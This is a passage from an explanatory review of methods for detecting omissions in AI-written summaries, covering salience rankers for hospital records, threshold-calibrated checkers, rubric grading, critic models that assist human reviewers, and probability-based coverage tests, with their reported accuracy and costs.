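2. A much smaller model learned from 3,500 of these admissions to predict which sentences would get a 1 or a 2.
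3. For a new admission, the small model ranks all the sentences by salience.
4. A large language model checks the top 100 against the new summary.

Once the detector is in use, only the last step needs a large model, and that step never involves more than 100 sentences, however long the record is.

On 750 admissions held out from the small model's training, OmitEHR ranked sentences with an AUROC of 0.828. Ranking them by length gave 0.593, and a simple model based on word choice gave 0.767. GPT-5-mini reached 0.806 when Lin and colleagues prompted it to estimate how likely a physician was to include each sentence.

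OmitEHR's lead over GPT-5-mini is small and may not reflect better judgement. GPT-5-mini also generated the labels used as the correct answers, and OmitEHR was trained on the same kind of labels. These labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians (kappas of 0.45 and 0.41). When Lin and colleagues instead used the clinicians' labels for 300 sentences as the correct answers, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and OmitEHR 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance.

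Giving the model the rest of the record helped less than one might expect. A version of OmitEHR that scored each sentence separately, using its wording and details such as its position and how often it recurred, still had an AUROC of 0.825. Facts whose importance depends on something many pages away may be rare, or the model may not have learned to recognise them.

The clearer evidence for OmitEHR comes from the two clinicians' review of 25 AI summaries. For each summary, they judged the ten omissions that OmitEHR ranked most likely and the ten ranked most likely by a similar system in which GPT-5-mini rated importance.

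| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Top-ranked candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |

The two systems did about equally well on their first choice, and OmitEHR's advantage came from the rest of the list. Judging importance was still its main weakness. Of its 250 candidates, 179 were rejected by at least one clinician. In 146 of these cases a clinician called the information unimportant, and in 66 a clinician found that the summary already contained it. Some candidates drew both objections.

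The review shows how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many real omissions OmitEHR missed. To find that out, clinicians would have had to read the entire records, which average about 580 sentences, and Lin and colleagues didn't have the resources for this. For 25 admissions, it would have meant reading about 14,500 sentences instead of 500 candidates. Users of the detector don't have to read the whole source, but someone has to do so for at least a sample of patients before anyone can say how far to trust a summary that passes.

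Lin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about what the detector misses. They trained another version to predict only the sentences whose content the clinician's summary stated directly. Its 100 top-ranked sentences included 78.5% of them, so about a fifth would not have reached the coverage check. The loss of information is probably smaller, because hospital notes are repetitive and another sentence in the top 100 may state the same fact.

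Checking one summary cost $0.03 and took 18 seconds with GPT-5-mini as the coverage checker, or $0.13 and 20 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The check cost about six times as much when the same models also judged the importance of every sentence. Labeling the 5,000 admissions cost a one-time $678. With GPT-5-mini, OmitEHR saves about 13 cents per summary, so the labels would pay for themselves after roughly 5,100 summaries, or about 900 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

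These sums leave out the largest expense, the time clinicians spent writing 5,000 summaries. OmitEHR relies on those clinicians to decide what is important. A hospital pays nothing extra for their work, since they wrote the summaries for other reasons, but if they tend to leave out something they should include, the model learns to rank it low. The approach also needs summaries that people wrote without help from language models. Hospitals will produce fewer such summaries as models take over the writing, and Lin and colleagues used ones from before the models were widespread.

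### Judging importance every time, or not at all

CARE, Bedi and colleagues' system, also separates importance from coverage, but it has a language model judge both whenever someone checks a summary. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and five times for absence from the summary. CARE then shows the reader every sentence whose average ratings both pass a threshold.

Bedi and colleagues chose the thresholds using documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had labelled the omissions. They set the thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to show is at most 15%. OmitEHR has no such guarantee.

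The guarantee requires a lot of reading. On three collections of long documents, CARE showed the reader between 62% and 72% of the source sentences. For hospital discharge summaries, this averaged 236 sentences, or about two thirds of the source. It showed less of short texts, with 29% of the sentences in doctor-patient consultations and 26% in radiology reports. Checking one of the long discharge summaries cost about $0.87, mostly for judging importance.

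The guarantee also concerns an average, so individual summaries can still have gaps. CARE left at least one omission unshown in 56% to 94% of long documents, depending on the collection. The guarantee also holds only for the importance labels that Bedi and colleagues used to set the thresholds. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the consultations, CARE had failed to show an average of 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so it met the 15% target by only one clinician's labels.

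In a small trial, clinicians who saw CARE's flags also looked for other omissions. They highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, compared with 50.4% without CARE, though this increase could be due to chance. The reviews took no longer. CARE's flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%, which they would have missed if they had only compared the flagged sentences with the summary.

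Another approach is to leave importance out. Oukelmoun and colleagues did this in EmbedKDECheck, which represents every word as a point in a space where words with related meanings lie close together. The program estimates how densely the summary's words fill each part of the space, then gives each source word *w* a score of

(lowest density at any word in the summary) / (density at *w*).

A score above 1 means that *w* lies in an emptier region than any word in the summary, so the summary probably contains nothing similar. The summary's overall score is the highest score of any source word. For example, if a report describes a patient who had a hepatectomy (the removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterwards, and the summary mentions only that the patient had surgery, "hepatectomy" and "infection" get high scores.

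The method runs on an ordinary computer and reached an F1 of 0.91 on summaries of French medical reports, but the omissions in this test were very large. To create them, Oukelmoun and colleagues deleted about half of each report's sentences before GPT-4 summarised it. They had found that deleting fewer sentences often produced only minor omissions or none. When Karkehabadi and colleagues tested an English version on summaries that each lacked one detail, its AUROC was 0.501, which is no better than chance.

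Even if EmbedKDECheck could detect small gaps, it would treat an unusual word from a routine line the same way as a drug allergy. This may not matter much in reports of about 350 words, like those in the French test. But a long hospital record contains hundreds of sentences that don't belong in the summary, and someone would have to decide which of the resulting warnings to ignore.

### Writing the criteria first

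A rubric lists what a good text should contain, so the marker doesn't have to decide. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics for GAMUT, a test of how complete language models' answers are. GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. In one, the model has to identify a dish, list its key ingredients and explain how to prepare it. The answers draw on general knowledge instead of one source, so this isn't quite summarising, but the marker still has to find what is missing.

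Each rubric sorts its requirements into three tiers: facts that a correct answer must contain, facts that make it more useful, and background. It also distinguishes lists in which every item is necessary from lists in which any few are enough. If a question asks which dishes use a certain ingredient and the rubric lists seven, an answer might need to mention any two of them. Mentioning more earns extra credit in the tier below, and mentioning a dish that isn't on the list has no effect. About 86% of the rubrics contain one of these flexible lists. Like the tiers of a pyramid, they allow two answers with different content to be equally good.

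Fixed rules then turn the rubric into about 15 separate checks. For each check, a model judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks in each group, the score for a tier is

(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

Suppose a tier has ten checks, and an answer meets six, partly meets two and misses two. Its score is 7 / 10, or 0.7. If it contradicts one of the missed facts instead of leaving it out, the score falls to 5 / 11, or 0.45, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The three tiers count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the final score.

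Omissions were the most common fault. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. The weakest missed 68% and contradicted 8%.

Once the criteria were settled, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked all 14 models in the same order, and their scores never differed by more than 1.8 points out of 100. A smaller judge was more lenient, but it changed the order only between models with similar scores.

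Writing the criteria was much harder than applying them and required more expertise. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web and drafted a rubric, then searched again from scratch to fill the gaps. A small team of trained annotators revised the result in two rounds, with another automatic revision in between. Chen and colleagues used this team because ordinary annotators could not improve on the model's drafts.

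As with other rubrics, agreement between judges doesn't show that the criteria are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics and also came first in the test. The two judges gave its answers the same score, so it did not gain by marking its own work. But both judges used rubrics based on Gemini's drafts, which may have favoured the kinds of facts that Gemini tends to include. People revised the drafts, which should have reduced any such bias, and Gemini may simply have given the best answers.

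A list of required facts can have omissions too. Fox and colleagues prepared lists of what a clinical note must contain, then had a model review each list for trivial items and for important content missing from the transcript's coverage. For this review, the model has to go back to the transcript and decide what matters, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. Two other reviews checked for unsupported items and for information from outside the transcript. After a single revision, they repeated only the review for unsupported items, so no model checked the revised list for missing content.

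Writing a rubric for one patient's record is a lot of work just to check one summary, as is building a pyramid. A hospital could instead write general criteria for all its summaries, for example that they must mention allergies and changes in medication, but the checker would still have to search each record for these.

General criteria help a checker catch the omissions that someone foresaw. If a factory had a list of what every incident summary must report, and the list included injuries, a checker who followed it would notice that a summary left out two injured workers. But if a locked fire exit had delayed the rescue, and nobody had thought to list fire exits, a summary that omitted the locked exit would pass.

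### Having a critic name the missing item

A checker's task is also much smaller if someone else says what is missing, because the checker then has one claim to examine. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using language models far weaker than today's. They trained the models to criticise topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

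People then looked for flaws in summaries of this kind. Some people had eight critiques from a model to help them, and they found about 50% more flaws than those without. Most of the critiques were about missing information, and the number of flaws people found also rose most for flaws of this type. Many of the extra flaws were minor, but people found more serious ones too.

A higher count could just mean that people accepted bad suggestions. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had other people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers with suggestions found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged about the same share of critiques valid in both groups, 71% with suggestions and 73% without, so the suggestions did not lead to many more false complaints.

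Even with help, the reviewers missed more than half of the intended flaws, though they had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. They evidently stopped too soon, which is easy to do when nothing on the page shows that flaws remain.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the same model could write a summary, recognise a flawed one and explain what was wrong. They measured all three by the quality of the summaries that resulted:

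- For writing, they took a single summary from the model.
- For recognising flaws, the model wrote two summaries and they kept the one that it rated less likely to be flawed.
- For explaining flaws, the model wrote two summaries and a critique of each, and they kept the one whose critique people considered less serious.

Both ways of choosing between two summaries gave better results than taking a single one. The models could therefore check summaries somewhat better than they could write them, which counts against the strictest version of the claim that checking is as hard as writing. However, the topic already determined much of what was important. Someone summarising a story's setting, or checking such a summary, can ignore most of the plot.

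Choosing by the model's own rating worked better than choosing by its critiques. The models were better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at saying why, and the gap was about as large for larger models. Part of the gap may come from clues such as writing style, which can help predict whether people will find fault with a summary but don't reveal the fault. The gap depended on the task, and was reversed for addition and reading comprehension.

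In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critique consists of a claim and a "witness", enough evidence for someone with limited time to decide whether the claim is true. For an omission, the witness could be the source passage that contains the missing fact. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) gives an example of a critique that lacks a witness. The critic says that an answer should include the African Union's response but not what the response was, so anyone correcting the answer has to look it up.

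Showing that something is missing from a text takes different evidence from showing that it is there. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a model that examines reviewers' complaints about scientific papers, including complaints that something is missing. The model can reject a complaint only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. To uphold a complaint, the model must list at least three terms that it searched for in the paper and did not find.

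With a summary, this search is short, because the critic supplies the passage from the source and the judge only has to look through a page or less to see whether the summary contains the same fact. The judge also has to decide whether the fact belongs there. A critic could correctly say that the 30-word summary for the plant's manager leaves out the postponed inspection, and the judge would be right to ignore the criticism.

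The more serious limitation is that a summary may still have omissions when a critic names none. How much reassurance the critic's finding gives depends on how many omissions the critic usually overlooks, and measuring that requires another check for omissions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) includes instructions for a model to compare two critiques of a summary and decide whether each one covers everything significant or overlooks an important issue. The model can't do this reliably without knowing what is wrong with the summary, including what it leaves out. Using a critic therefore moves the search from the judge to the critic, who still has to go through the source and decide what matters.

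### Testing for one named fact

In the narrowest test, someone has already chosen a fact, and the checker only has to decide whether the summary expresses it. In COVERAGE-TRACE, Karkehabadi and colleagues do this by changing the fact in the source. If a summary says that two workers were hurt, it should become a less plausible summary of the source when the number there is changed to five. If the summary doesn't mention the workers, the change should make little difference.

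A language model can measure plausibility because it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a source *X* and a summary *S* with *T* tokens, the method calculates the average log-probability,

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1 / *T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | *X* and the earlier tokens of *S*).

It then replaces the chosen fact to make an altered source, *X*′, and calculates the same quantity for the same summary. The drop is

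Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′).

A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. Suppose a ten-token summary includes the word "two", and changing the source lowers that word's probability from 0.8 to 0.1 without affecting the other tokens. Then Δ is (ln 0.8 − ln 0.1) / 10, or about 0.21. For a summary that doesn't mention the workers, Δ would be close to 0. The method averages Δ over up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

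Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The two summaries in each pair were the same except that one left out the chosen fact. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. The best method that only compared texts, a small model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, scored 0.640.

The result depended on changing the right fact. When Karkehabadi and colleagues shuffled the replacements, so that each summary was paired with a change meant for another, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting the chosen fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it, while deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to chance.

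However, the method responds to wording as well as meaning. In one test, Karkehabadi and colleagues rephrased the fact without changing its meaning, measured how much this lowered the summary's probability, and subtracted that from the effect of changing the meaning. AUROC fell from between 0.713 and 0.779 for the unadjusted method with a single replacement to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source affected the complete summary more than the incomplete one, as it should. But changing "simple" to "straightforward", which means almost the same thing, affected the incomplete summary more.

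The test set was also small, with only 80 pairs, and an automatic check found faults in the construction of 12 of them, although leaving those out hardly changed the results. Many of the omissions were losses of precision. One summary said "a large share" of primary schools instead of "nearly three quarters", and another said "lighter alloy" instead of "titanium". Whether such a summary has left out the fact depends partly on how an omission is defined, which makes the comparison harder than when a fact is plainly present or absent.

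Current large models would probably do better than the small text-comparison methods in this test, but they also make mistakes. In the review of OmitEHR, Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked all 250 candidates as absent from the summaries, and at least one clinician disagreed in 66 cases. These errors were still less common than errors about importance. Both clinicians rejected 109 of the candidates. They gave the same reason for 68 of these, rejecting 59 as unimportant and nine as already covered by the summaries.

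Someone could try to avoid choosing which fact to test by testing every sentence in the source. With 600 sentences and three replacements for each, the model would have to score the summary 1,801 times, once with the original source and 1,800 times with altered versions. Even if every answer were correct, the test would produce a list of several hundred absent facts, most of which the writer was right to leave out.
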